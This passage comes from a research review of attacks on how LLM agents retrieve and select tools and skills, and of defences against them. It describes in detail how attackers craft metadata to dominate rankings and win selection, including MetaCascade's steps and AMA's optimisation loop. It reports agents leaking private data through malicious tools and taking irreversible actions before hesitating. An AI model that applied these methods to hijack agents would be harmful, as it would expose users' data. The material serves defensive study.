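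Stuffing a single skill with keywords got it into the list for 46.6% of queries. Badhe and Tiwari give an average of 0.38 malicious skills per list for this attack, but the average would be at least 0.466 if 46.6% of lists contained one, so at least one of the two figures must be wrong.

### Text written only for the agent rarely ranks first

Many studies of malicious skills leave out the search that would have to find them. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026), for example, assumes that the user has already installed the attacker's skill. *Surviving the Router* (Najjar, Scionis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such assumptions matter.

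Najjar and colleagues used 75 tasks in eight categories and 2,000 benign skills, including the correct ones for the tasks. The attacker published one skill per category, and they counted how often the router ranked it first. They compared two ways of writing the skill. SkillJect, an earlier method, revises a skill's instructions until an agent obeys them, without accounting for the router. Their own method, CORSA, has a language model revise the name, description and body based on which tasks the skill ranked first for. CORSA optimises only for ranking first, then for both ranking first and getting the agent to obey.

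| Skill | Ranked first |
|---|---|
| Benign skill | 100% |
| SkillJect | 11.0% |
| CORSA | 32.3% |

An attack that always works once the agent has loaded the skill would therefore succeed for only about 11% of tasks if the agent loaded the top-ranked skill. Najjar and colleagues estimate that routing reduces the success of existing attacks by 87% to 97%. Instructions aimed at the agent don't make a file more relevant to the request, so the ranking filters out text that wasn't written to influence it. CORSA's result shows that this filter is much weaker against an attacker who takes the router into account.

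The fall from 100% to 11% probably overstates the effect of the malicious text. Each attacker's skill has to serve a whole category, whereas a benign skill can be made for a single task. The perfect score for benign skills is also unusually high. In *SkillRep* (2026), three skill retrievers ranked a correct skill first for only 64% to 65% of requests on a benchmark of the same size (75 requests).

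The 11% figure is approximate. An attack must rank first to be completed, but in some categories the reported rate of completed attacks is slightly higher than the first-place rate. Comparing SkillJect with CORSA is more informative because both attacks had to cover the same categories.

Ranking first is also a strict criterion, because many agents receive several candidates. *MetaCascade* (Wen, Deng et al., 2026) tested SkillJect on other catalogues, with five candidates retrieved per task. SkillJect ranked first for only about 5% of tasks but was among the five for about 74%, so retrieval excludes it much less often when an agent considers all five.

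CORSA's skills kept most of their advantage when Najjar and colleagues reworded the tasks, ranking first for 30.0%. On new tasks from the same categories, the rate fell to 13.9%. SkillJect's skills ranked first for 4.0% of the reworded tasks and 0.2% of the new ones. A harder catalogue with 780 extra skills on similar topics made little difference to CORSA's skills, which ranked first for 33.3% of tasks.

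### When the attacker can query the router

Unlike the attackers in ToolHijacker and ToolFlood, CORSA's attacker can query the router's scoring function. A public registry might show only the order of its results, or limit the number of searches. In that case, the attacker could optimise the text on a different router and hope that it also works on the registry's.

Najjar and colleagues tested this with five routers. Two of them, BM25 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, rank skills in one step. The other three add a reranker, a model that reads the request together with each shortlisted text and reorders the shortlist. Each row of the table gives the share of tasks for which the attacker's skill ranked first under one type of attack.

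| Optimised on | SkillRouter (reranker) | BM25 | text-embedding-3-large | R3 (reranker) | Qwen3-8B (reranker) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillRouter | 38.3% | 37.8% | 16.4% | 33.3% | 9.8% |
| BM25 | 37.8% | 51.8% | 20.3% | 38.3% | 14.8% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 22.0% | 24.1% | 26.5% | 22.0% | 13.1% |

The attack worked best on the router the attacker had optimised it for, but it often worked on other routers too. BM25 was the easiest to attack directly. Text optimised on BM25 did nearly as well on SkillRouter as text optimised on SkillRouter. An attacker can run BM25 on a laptop, so keeping a registry's scores secret would be only a partial defence.

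Qwen3-8B resisted the transferred attacks best, but it may be less robust than it appears because nobody optimised an attack against it. The table has no row for it for the same reason.

### MetaCascade: changing only the name and description

Wen and colleagues studied an attacker who downloads a public skill, rewrites its name and description, and uploads the result as a new skill. The attack succeeds only if this skill enters the top five and the agent then chooses it. MetaCascade prepares the text in these steps:

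1. A language model reads the original skill and lists what it can do, with its inputs, outputs and limits.
2. The model writes eight versions of the skill with the same abilities but a different organisation and emphasis.
3. The attacker sets four versions aside as competitors and has the model write a new name and description from what the other four have in common.
4. Another model call, acting as a shadow selector, chooses between the new text and the four competitors on four sample tasks, three times each in shuffled order.
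5. The model suggests why the text lost and revises it. This continues for up to three rounds, or until the text wins at least 80% of the contests.

The attacker never queries the retriever. The finished name and description can have up to 1,290 characters, enough to mention many tasks, inputs and outputs.

Wen and colleagues used four collections totaling 102,368 skills, including 29,543 from ClawHub. They attacked 1,540 of the skills and tested them on 7,690 new tasks, with text-embedding-3-small as the retriever and two agents, Hermes and OpenClaw, both using GPT-5.4. MetaCascade's skill entered the top five for 92.8% of tasks and ranked first for 49.8%, and the agents chose it for 74.2%.

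MetaCascade's 92.8% rate of entering the top five is weaker evidence of its effect on ranking than it appears. Wen and colleagues generated each task from the skill that the attacker had copied, so even an unaltered copy would probably have ranked high. They compared MetaCascade with other attacks but not with an unaltered copy. One of the weaker attacks entered the top five almost as often, at 90.1%. The rate of reaching first place is a better measure of the effect on ranking, and MetaCascade's was 15 points higher than the next best attack's.

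Removing parts of the method shows which steps help with retrieval and which with selection.

| Version | Ranked first | Chosen by the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 49.8% | 74.2% |
| Without competition and revision | 49.0% | 50.0% |
| Without the eight versions | 36.2% | 59.8% |

Drawing on several versions improved the ranking, probably because the resulting text was close to more of the ways a task can be worded. Competition and revision hardly affected the ranking but raised by 24 percentage points the share of tasks for which the agent chose the skill. Saha and colleagues tested ranking and selection separately, but MetaCascade shows that a single name and description can succeed at both, as ToolHijacker's single tool description did.

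The same text worked with other embedding models without further optimisation. With text-embedding-3-large, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and BGE-M3, the agents chose the skill for an average of 69.7% to 76.3% of tasks, depending on the model. Wen and colleagues ran all of these experiments offline and published nothing to a live registry.

### Embedding the whole file or only the description

A registry's operator must choose how much of each skill to embed, and embedding the whole file usually gives better results. In the SkillRouter experiments, removing the body lowered routing accuracy by 37 to 44 points. *SkillRet* (2026) also reports that full documents consistently beat names and descriptions.

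Not all systems index a skill's full instructions. *Comparative Approaches to Agent Retrieval over Large Skill Libraries* (2026) describes a production system that embeds only the name and description, because adding the body made retrieval worse with MiniLM, which accepts only short texts. *SkillBrowser* (2026) searches structured fields, such as a skill's capabilities, conditions of use and example requests.

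None of the attack studies ran the same attack on both kinds of index, so the security trade-off can only be inferred. A whole file gives the attacker much more room, including places where neither the selector nor a person browsing the registry is likely to notice the added text. Adding twenty tokens, just 1% of a typical file, raised the similarity score on OpenAI's model by 16.4% on average. Requiring a substantial body wouldn't be much of an obstacle, since the attacker can copy one from a popular skill.

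If the registry embeds only a short description, the same 20 tokens could be half the text and might shift the vector further. But the selector also reads that text, so clumsy additions can backfire, as they did in one ToolHijacker test. This doesn't protect against fluent text like MetaCascade's.

A short description therefore seems safer against crude additions, at a considerable cost in retrieval quality.

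### Whether rerankers help

A reranker might detect that a file is mostly about something other than the request. Wen and colleagues added two rerankers, one at a time. SkillRouter's reranker reads each candidate's full text, and SkillResolve also takes into account which candidates have the same capability. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent chose the attacker's skill, averaged over both agents and all four collections. Skill-Inject puts instructions to the agent in the skill file, and Semantic+ combines Saha and colleagues' ranking text with promotional sentences.

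| Attack | No reranker | SkillRouter | SkillResolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCascade | 74.2% | 66.9% | 64.3% |
| Skill-Inject | 38.7% | 17.5% | 33.4% |
| Semantic+ | 37.2% | 19.1% | 24.2% |
| SkillJect | 28.2% | 9.2% | 7.5% |

SkillRouter's reranker cut the three weaker attacks by about half or more, but MetaCascade by only about a tenth. We would expect this if rerankers penalise irrelevant text, because MetaCascade's description accurately and thoroughly explains what the copied skill does. The results don't separate changes in ranking from changes in the agent's choice, so part of the drop may come from the agents' preference for skills near the top of the list.

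In Najjar and colleagues' test, the SkillRouter system with its reranker was also easier to attack directly (38.3%) than text-embedding-3-large without one (26.5%). This shows that a reranker offers limited protection when the attacker can optimise against the whole system. The reranker may not have caused the higher figure, because the embedding models differ too.

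## What the agent does with a manipulated list

The selector still has to pick from the list, no matter how an attacker changes the ranking. Its options depend on how many benign tools are left.

### One request, three lists

Jawad and Brunel give the retrieved lists for a few of their test queries. In one, a user asks for a schedule for learning and reviewing a language. The table shows the list without an attack, a mixed list, and the list under ToolFlood. The mixed list came from reordering the flooded results to favour variety. An asterisk marks the attacker's tools.

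| Place | No attack | Mixed | Wholly the attacker's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MemoryTool | daily_routine_integration* | daily_routine_integration* |
| 2 | speak | MemoryTool | review_schedule_creator* |
| 3 | MixerBox_Translate | review_sessions* | review_schedule_guide* |
| 4 | Glowing | comprehensive_learning_plan* | daily_learning_scheduler* |
| 5 | CourseTool | review_schedule_creator* | daily_schedule* |

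With the first list, the selector can choose a suitable tool or an unsuitable one, such as a translation tool, which is unlikely to produce a schedule. It can also ask the user a question or answer without a tool (abstain). None of these outcomes benefits the attacker.

With the mixed list, the selector can still choose MemoryTool, which ranked first before the attack, but a wrong choice may now run a hostile tool. With the third list, the selector can only pick one of the attacker's tools, ask or abstain.

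The third list looks normal. The attacker's tool names fit the request better than the benign ones, so picking one is reasonable given the information available to the selector.

### A failed task and a hostile call

ASR does not measure the harm, which depends on both whether the agent calls a hostile tool and whether the user's task gets done.

| | Task completed | Task not completed |
|---|---|---|
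| No hostile call | A benign tool does the job, or the model answers well by itself | The agent abstains without a useful answer, or picks an unsuitable benign tool |
| Hostile call | The tool does the job and also steals data | The tool does nothing useful |

Jawad and Brunel tested non-functional tools, so their experiments belong in the bottom right cell.

*Attractive Metadata Attack* (AMA; Mo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that steal data while the task continues. The researchers gave each agent an invented user profile with 11 kinds of personal information and told it not to disclose that information. The attacker's tool requested private information through its parameters. The table gives results for an attacker who knows the agent's field and its other tools.

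| Model | Task completed | Attacker's tool called | Requested parameters supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.4% | 95.6% | 94.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99.7% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 97.1% | 94.5% | 92.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.9% | 81.4% | 81.1% |

The last two columns are nearly equal, so an agent that called the tool almost always supplied the requested information, despite the instruction. Credit card numbers were the only notable exception.

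The completion rates are less convincing. When the agents ran through MCP, the completion rate and the call rate matched to two decimal places in four of eight settings. In one of them, Qwen 2.5 scored 27.33% on both. A task may have counted as complete only if the agent called the attacker's tool, in which case a high completion rate doesn't show that users got what they wanted.

### When the selector abstains

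Abstention can push ASR below TDR. Let u be the share of all queries for which the attacker holds the whole list but the selector doesn't call a tool. Let p be the share for which the list still contains a benign tool but the selector picks an attacker's. Then

ASR = TDR − u + p

ASR is lower than TDR only when u is larger than p, which requires abstentions.

Jawad and Brunel measured abstention on ToolBench with 100 attacker's tools and k = 5.

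| Selector | Abstained before the attack | Abstained under ToolFlood |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.2% | 3.8% |

GPT-4o had a TDR of 89.4% and an ASR of 84.8% in this setting, so u exceeded p by 4.6 points. Even if all its abstentions were on dominated lists, it picked an attacker's tool from at least 92% of those lists.

Jawad and Brunel argue that ASR understates the harm, because the task still fails when the selector abstains. This is true when the request needs a tool, as a question about current air quality does. But a language model can write a study schedule without a tool, so abstaining may be the best outcome for the user in that case.

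### When some benign tools remain

In one ToolBench experiment, Jawad and Brunel created 28 attack tools aimed at an agent that retrieves one tool, then tested them on an agent that retrieves ten. The attack tools never filled all ten places in the list, but GPT-4o-mini still picked one of them for 62% of queries.

Shortening user requests to eight words had a similar effect with GPT-4o and 100 attacker tools. TDR fell from 89.4% to 78.0%, but ASR fell only from 84.6% to 82.8%. The extra benign tools that reached the list rarely changed the outcome.

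It is less clear how often a remaining benign tool protects the user. In the abstention experiment, GPT-4o abstained on 7.0% of queries, which implies that it picked an attacker's tool from a mixed list (one that also contained a benign tool) on at most 2.4% of queries. Mixed lists made up 10.6% of all lists, so GPT-4o picked an attacker's tool from at most 23% of them. In the main ToolBench results, it did so from at least 40% of mixed lists. Both figures may be right, because the attacks used different numbers of tools (100 and 145) and some mixed lists may have contained only one or two of the attacker's tools.

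### Making a visible tool more attractive

AMA and ToolTweak both aim to win the selector's choice while benign tools are still visible. In AMA, a language model writes the attacker's tools and improves them through repeated tests:

1. The attacker collects sample queries and ordinary tools from public datasets.
2. The model writes a batch of candidate tools, each with a name, a description and a parameter schema.
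3. The attacker offers each candidate to an agent alongside the ordinary tools and records p, the share of queries for which the agent picks it. (This p is different from the one in the ASR formula.)
4. The attacker scores the candidate as p + λ(p − p₀), where p₀ is the share for the earlier candidate it was based on and λ is a positive weight.
5. The model writes new candidates based on the best ones, and the process repeats until one is chosen often enough or the rounds run out.

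The second term in the score rewards improvement. With λ = 1, a candidate that rose from 40% to 60% scores 0.80, while one that rose from 68% to 70% scores 0.72. The attacker would therefore prefer to develop the first, even though agents currently choose the second more often.

Knowing the agent's field helps the attacker much more with some models than with others. Without that knowledge, AMA's ASR fell from 95.6% to 83.1% with Gemma 3 and from 81.4% to 23.1% with GPT-4o-mini.

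ToolTweak changes only a tool's name and description, not its parameters. The attacker is an ordinary provider who can see competing tools, a sample of user requests and statistics on how often agents call each tool. A language model rewrites the text over ten rounds, using the latest selection rate as feedback.

*ToolTweak* tested this on ten tasks, each with five tools that could do the job. The selector saw all five, so a fair share for each was about 20%. The persuasive suffix in the last column is a fixed set of claims about the tool's quality and popularity, adapted from work by Faghih and colleagues.

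| Selector | No attack | ToolTweak | Persuasive suffix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

The simple suffix beat ToolTweak with five of the six selectors, but it was easier to counter. When the selector's model first rewrote all the descriptions in neutral language, Grok's selection rate for the tool with the suffix fell to 22.7%, close to a fair share. After the same rewriting, DeepSeek still selected ToolTweak's tool 48.6% of the time.

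The ToolTweak figures are probably somewhat too high, because each is the best of ten rounds and was apparently measured on the same queries that guided the rewriting. Small details can also influence selection. Two tools that were identical except for a final "1" or "2" in their names had very different selection rates.

*Spoofing the Toolbox* (2026) describes a newer attack of this kind, in which the attacker also tries to make the malicious description indistinguishable from a benign one, so that a selector can't treat boastful wording as a warning sign.

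### Selection and hiding compared

Jawad and Brunel compared ToolFlood with AMA and ToolTweak on MetaTool, giving each attack the same number of tools. They added the tools to the full catalogue and let the retriever produce the list for the selector, GPT-4o. AMA and ToolTweak, however, were designed for tools already on the selector's list.

| Attack | 10 tools: ASR | 10 tools: TDR | 30 tools: ASR | 30 tools: TDR |
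|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | 76.6% | 45.4% | 80.0% | 66.6% |
| ToolTweak | 75.1% | 28.2% | 74.0% | 54.0% |
| ToolFlood | 77.2% | 76.0% | 87.8% | 90.2% |

With ten tools, AMA and ToolFlood differ by only 0.6 points in ASR, or three queries if the test used all 500, but their TDRs differ by more than 30 points. Under AMA, the agent chose a malicious tool from at least 57% of the lists that still contained a benign one. For ToolFlood, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 5%, so most of its success came from lists with no benign tool.

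An attack can get its tool selected even when benign tools remain in the list, but a better selector could help only if at least one does. A benign tool remained in 54.6% of lists when the attack used ten AMA tools, but in only 24% when it used ten ToolFlood tools.

ToolFlood with 30 tools also has an ASR below its TDR, so GPT-4o must have abstained on at least 2.4% of queries even though the attacker's tools filled the whole list.

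### Newer models and copied tools

Most of the selectors above date from 2024 or 2025. Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, tested newer ones, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model had access to two MCP servers, one legitimate and one run by the attacker. The user wanted to fetch and store a dataset, which the legitimate server's tool could do.

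The attacker's tool had either the same name as the legitimate one or an unrelated name. Its description was unrelated, copied, or rewritten to add claims of approval and security. Its schema either accepted the arguments the task needed or did not. This gave twelve combinations. Each had 50 trials per model, with ten wordings of the request repeated five times each. Half of the wordings stressed the trusted destination or the intended provider.

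The table shows five of the combinations. The first figure in each cell is the share of trials in which the model chose the attacker's tool, and the second is the share in which it asked for clarification or otherwise left the choice of provider open.

| Name | Description | Schema fits the task | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen3.7 Max | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
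| Same | Unrelated | No | 2% / 0% | 0% / 2% | 0% / 20% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same | Copied | No | 0% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 0% / 46% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Same | Copied | Yes | 100% / 0% | 6% / 94% | 84% / 16% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Same | With claims of authority | Yes | 96% / 0% | 26% / 74% | 70% / 30% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |
| Unrelated | With claims of authority | Yes | 4% / 0% | 0% / 22% | 42% / 56% | 20% / 0% | 50% / 0% |

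The attack worked best when the name, description and schema all matched the task. A shared name alone was not enough. The schema made the largest difference. When the name was the same and the description was copied, matching the schema as well raised the average rate from zero to 78%.

Across all twelve combinations, GPT-5.4 chose the legitimate tool in about 82% of trials and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 76%. GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's tool in all its remaining trials and never asked, while Claude chose it in about 3% of all trials and asked in about 22%. These averages weight twelve artificial cases equally, so they don't predict error rates in ordinary use.

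The 100% rates are odd because the two tools look practically the same when the attacker copies everything, and a model choosing at random would pick the attacker's about half the time. Something other than the wording probably decided these trials, perhaps the order of the tools or the way the client handled duplicate names. *ToolTweak* found that Qwen 2.5 strongly preferred the first tool on the list, so it shuffled the order.

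Anbiaee and colleagues then increased the number of the attacker's tools from one to ten. In all the rows below, the attacker's tools had the same name as the legitimate one, or nearly the same name where the client didn't allow duplicates.

| Model and outcome | Description | Schema fits | 1 tool | 3 tools | 5 tools | 10 tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 chose the attacker's | Copied | No | 0% | 12% | 26% | 34% |
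| Claude Sonnet 5 asked | Copied | No | 22% | 46% | 72% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 chose the attacker's | With claims of authority | Yes | 26% | 34% | 36% | 42% |
| Qwen3.7 Max chose the attacker's | Unrelated | Yes | 40% | 86% | 88% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3 chose the attacker's | With claims of authority | No | 56% | 26% | 0% | 0% |

More tools usually helped the attacker, though DeepSeek was a clear exception. When the tools had copied descriptions but an unsuitable schema, Claude asked more questions but didn't make more wrong choices. The attacker could still stop the task from running automatically, since Claude asked a question in every trial with ten such tools.

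Claude may be less cautious when the attacker's tools fit the task well. With 50 trials, the rise from 26% to 42% could be due to chance, but the rate went up at every step.

### Caution when the right tool is missing

The legitimate tool was always visible in these trials, and Claude asked most often when two tools looked almost alike. A list that ToolFlood has filled contains no legitimate tool to compare with the others. Anbiaee and colleagues did not test such lists, and Jawad and Brunel did not test the newer models, so it is unknown how often Claude Sonnet 5 would hesitate with such a list.

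Agents may not reliably reject an attacker's tools. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026), leading models avoided calling a tool only 80.2% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant. An attacker's tools are harder to reject than irrelevant ones because their descriptions match the request.

A model can be more likely to call an unsuitable tool when details in the request fit the tool's parameters. In *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models requests that the only available tool could not serve. For example, a user asks whether a game is on sale for PlayStation, but the tool checks prices for Nintendo Switch. The game title and region in the request still fit the tool's parameters.

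Five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, called such tools in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases. They called randomly chosen tools in at most 0.16% of cases. Adding more tool parameters that matched details in the request raised the rate for such tools to as much as 90.4%. An attacker writes both the schema and the description and can make them fit common requests.

Larger models also struggle to recognize when they should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and refuse or ask for clarification on the other, for example because a necessary tool is missing. A model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. That figure covers eight reasons for not acting, not only missing tools.

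Some agents in these tests took an irreversible action and only then said they should not proceed. That is too late if the first call has already sent private data to an attacker.

Training or instructing a model to be more cautious can also make it miss tools it needs. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026), letting models reason before acting reduced unnecessary calls but made the models more likely to skip necessary ones.

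If the agent asks the user a question, it helps only if it leads the agent to tools outside the current list. Asking the user to choose among five tools that all belong to the attacker would change nothing. If the user in Lyon replies that they want the city's own air-quality index, however, the agent can search for it by name. That query may be closer to the genuine tool than to any of the attacker's, unless the attacker has also copied the name.

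## Filtering, re-ranking and hub detection

A defence against top-k domination has to act before the selector receives the retrieved tools. Jawad and Brunel tested four defences that work on a tool's text or vector. In each test, the attacker added 100 tools per task to ToolBench, the retriever returned five tools, and GPT-4o selected from them.

| Defence | ASR | TDR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8% | 89.4% |
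| Llama Prompt Guard | 84.8% | 89.4% |
| Hybrid retrieval | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| Semantic deduplication | 83.6% | 74.6% |
| Re-ranking for variety (MMR) | 74.6% | 40.2% |

They also tested reputation scores and a limit on tools per publisher, which depend on who published a tool rather than on its metadata.

The attacker did not adapt to any of these defences, so the table probably overstates how well they work. Jawad and Brunel do not report how much the defences degrade retrieval when there is no attack, for example how often they remove a suitable benign tool.

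### Instruction filters and hybrid search

Llama Prompt Guard, an 86-million-parameter classifier from Meta, flags text likely to be a prompt injection. The defence drops any tool whose metadata the classifier flags. This had no effect on ToolFlood because its tool descriptions contain no instructions.

A filter of this kind is better suited to descriptions that give the model orders, but simple versions miss many of those too. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends scanning descriptions for imperative verbs, web addresses, encoded content and claims of authority when a publisher registers a tool, but scanning alone rejected fewer than half of the paper's attack scenarios.

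Hybrid retrieval could help if the attacker's descriptions were close to a query in embedding space but lacked its words. It lowered the attack success rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which is three queries if the test used all 500. Jawad and Brunel attribute the small drop to the variety of the attacker's tools. A more likely reason is that GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions after reading users' queries, so they share the queries' vocabulary.

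An operator may still want hybrid search for its accuracy on ordinary queries. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) reports that hybrid search ranked a correct tool first for about 85% of 45 queries on a live catalogue of 2,000 tools, and in the top five for 95.6%. Results were weakest for business reports, where tools for the Looker dashboard product dropped to fourth place when the query used payment terms instead of Looker's own vocabulary. An attacker who writes in the users' terms would have an advantage on such queries.

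### Removing near-duplicates

Semantic deduplication compares the retrieved tools with one another. Jawad and Brunel's version removes any tool whose cosine similarity to a higher-ranked tool exceeds 0.92, so an attacker can't fill the list with copies of one description.

TDR fell by about 15 points, which suggests that some dominated lists did contain near-copies, but ASR fell by only 1.2 points. If the retriever leaves the freed places empty, part of the drop in TDR may have occurred without benign tools returning to the lists.

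Most of the attacker's tools survive because two descriptions can both be close to a question without being close to each other. If two tools have the same similarity s to a question, their similarity to each other is

s² + (1 − s²)ρ

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the parts of their vectors that are perpendicular to the question's. ToolFlood's distance threshold of 0.3 corresponds to s = 0.7. If the perpendicular parts have nothing in common (ρ = 0), the tools' similarity to each other is only 0.49. It exceeds 0.92 only if ρ is above 0.84.

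A lower threshold would catch more of the attacker's tools but also more benign ones. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (Lee and Kim, 2026) measured this trade-off for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers questions from retrieved documents. A language model wrote groups of six passages, each group supporting one false answer. The table compares near-identical groups with varied ones on 500 questions. Word overlap is the number of distinct tokens two passages share, divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two combined. The other rows use similarity under the embedding model E5.

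| Filter | Near-identical groups caught | Varied groups caught | Legitimate same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap of at least 0.60 | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.90 | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.95 | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| E5 similarity of at least 0.99 | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The table may make the middle E5 threshold look better than it is, because it compares groups of false passages with pairs of legitimate ones. A group of six has 15 pairs. If one matching pair is enough to flag a group and the pairs are independent, a rate of 1.8% per pair would mean flagging about 24% of legitimate groups of six.

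ToolFlood's tools may be harder to detect than passages that must all support the same answer, since the tools only have to be relevant to the same requests. Similarity thresholds also don't carry over between embedding models. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) reports an average similarity between queries of 0.74 with E5-large but 0.06 with MiniLM.

Varying the false passages also made them more persuasive. Lee and Kim gave the model Qwen2.5-72B six false passages, two that supported the right answer and two fillers. The model gave the attacker's answer to 22.8% of questions when the false passages were varied and 4.0% when they were near-identical. It gave the right answer to only 19.2% and 16.4% of questions, respectively, because it often declined to answer or gave a different wrong answer. A tool selector may not behave the same way.

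### Re-ranking for variety

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein introduced for document search in 1998, builds the list one tool at a time. At each step it adds the candidate t with the highest score

λ Sim(q, t) − (1 − λ) max over s in L of Sim(t, s)

where q is the request, L is the list so far and Sim is cosine similarity. The first term rewards relevance and the second penalises similarity to a tool already on the list. The weight λ sets the balance, and λ = 1 gives the ordinary ranking. Jawad and Brunel used λ = 0.5 on the 50 tools closest to each request.

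When the list is empty, there are no selected tools to compare with, so the second term is zero and the first pick is always the tool most similar to the request, for any λ above zero. A malicious tool that ranks first before MMR still ranks first after it, and MMR makes no difference to an agent that retrieves only one tool.

In the Lyon example, the attacker's three tools have similarities of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.56 to the question and fill all three places. The table uses invented similarities between tools to show how MMR would choose the second tool when the attacker's tools resemble one another and when they differ.

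| Candidate | Similarity to request | Similarity to first pick (alike / varied) | Score if alike | Score if varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's second tool | 0.58 | 0.85 / 0.45 | −0.135 | 0.065 |
| Attacker's third tool | 0.56 | 0.80 / 0.48 | −0.120 | 0.040 |
| City air-quality index | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.025 | −0.025 |
| Pollution forecast | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Weather report | 0.49 | 0.52 | −0.015 | −0.015 |

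If the attacker's tools are alike, the attacker keeps first place but loses second place to the pollution forecast. The attacker also loses third place to the weather report, if the report isn't too similar to the forecast.

If the tools are varied, the attacker's second tool scores highest and joins the list. Adding a tool can only raise the penalty on the remaining candidates, so no benign tool can now score above 0.010. If the attacker's third tool is no closer to the second than to the first, it still scores 0.040 and takes the last place on the list. MMR then returns the same list as ordinary retrieval.

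ToolFlood's quota encourages this variety, because it leads the attacker to add tools for different questions. Jawad and Brunel describe the resulting set as spread over distinct sub-topics. They also give three lists before and after MMR:

| Request | Attacker's tools before MMR | Attacker's tools after MMR | First place after MMR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether an email address is disposable | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | Benign |
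| Find resources for tracking learning progress | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | Attacker's |
| Schedule language learning and review | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | Attacker's |

Jawad and Brunel label all three as ToolBench examples, but the last two requests match a MetaTool task. The examples illustrate how MMR works but don't measure how often it succeeds on ToolBench.

In the first example, MMR removed the attacker's tool from the email list, but it also removed two benign tools for detecting disposable addresses, apparently because they resembled the benign tool ranked first. A user who needed one of those two would be worse off.

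MMR cut TDR by 49 percentage points but ASR by only 10. With MMR, 59.8% of lists contained a benign tool, and GPT-4o picked an attacker's tool from at least 57% of those. Without a defence, it picked an attacker's tool from at most 23% of the lists that contained a benign one. This is probably because MMR adds benign tools to lists where the attacker's tools were closest to the request, but still ranks one of the attacker's tools first.

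The 50-tool limit also lets an attacker get around MMR by filling all 50 candidate places with malicious tools, which leaves no benign tool to bring back. Raising ToolFlood's quota from 5 to 10 increased the average set from 145 tools to 311. If that growth continued in proportion, a quota of 50 would take about 1,500 tools per task, which would be hard to hide. Selecting tools for variety is probably easier, but nobody appears to have tested either approach against MMR.

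### How a hub detector works

The defences above compare tools within one list, while a hub detector measures how often each item appears across many lists. A hub is an item retrieved for unusually many different queries. Some hubs arise naturally, because a point near the centre of the data tends to be close to many other points. *Hubness Reduction with Dual Bank Sinkhorn Normalization for Cross-Modal Retrieval* (2025) divides the usual remedies into centring the vectors and rescaling the similarity scores to offset an item's popularity.

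An attacker can create a much stronger hub than any natural one. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024), a single manipulated item ranked first for more than 21,000 of 25,000 image-search queries, while the strongest natural hub ranked first for 102. Methods for reducing natural hubs did not work against adversarial hubs aimed at one concept.

Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, present an open-source scanner from Cisco that looks for such items in a document index. It combines several measurements:

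- **Retrieval frequency:** The scanner runs thousands of sample queries and counts how often each item appears among the k nearest. Higher ranks and shorter distances count for more.
- **Outlier score:** This compares an item's frequency h with the rest of the index. The usual form is z = (h − median) / (1.4826 × MAD), where MAD is the median distance from the median. A few extreme hubs barely change either median, so they can't hide by raising the average.
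- **Spread:** The scanner groups the queries by meaning. If a share p_c of an item's appearances comes from group c, the score is −Σ p_c log p_c / log C, where C is the number of groups. It is 0 if all appearances come from one group and 1 if they are evenly divided.
- **Stability:** The scanner adds small random changes to the query vectors and checks whether the item keeps appearing. A hub near the centre of many queries usually does.

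The scanner ranks items for review by a weighted sum of these scores. It can also combine near-duplicates and measure frequency separately for each subject.

Habler and colleagues tested a hub detector on two image collections of about 5,000 items, each with ten planted hubs. The ten highest-scoring items included nine of the ten hubs, and the top 20 included all ten. On a collection of financial texts, the five highest-scoring items were the five planted hubs.

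Hubs aimed at one subject were harder to find. Their spread score was 0.06, compared with 0.92 for hubs aimed at all queries. When 15 benign hubs were also in the index, the top ten items included none of the ten subject-specific hubs. Scanning with queries from that subject found all ten.

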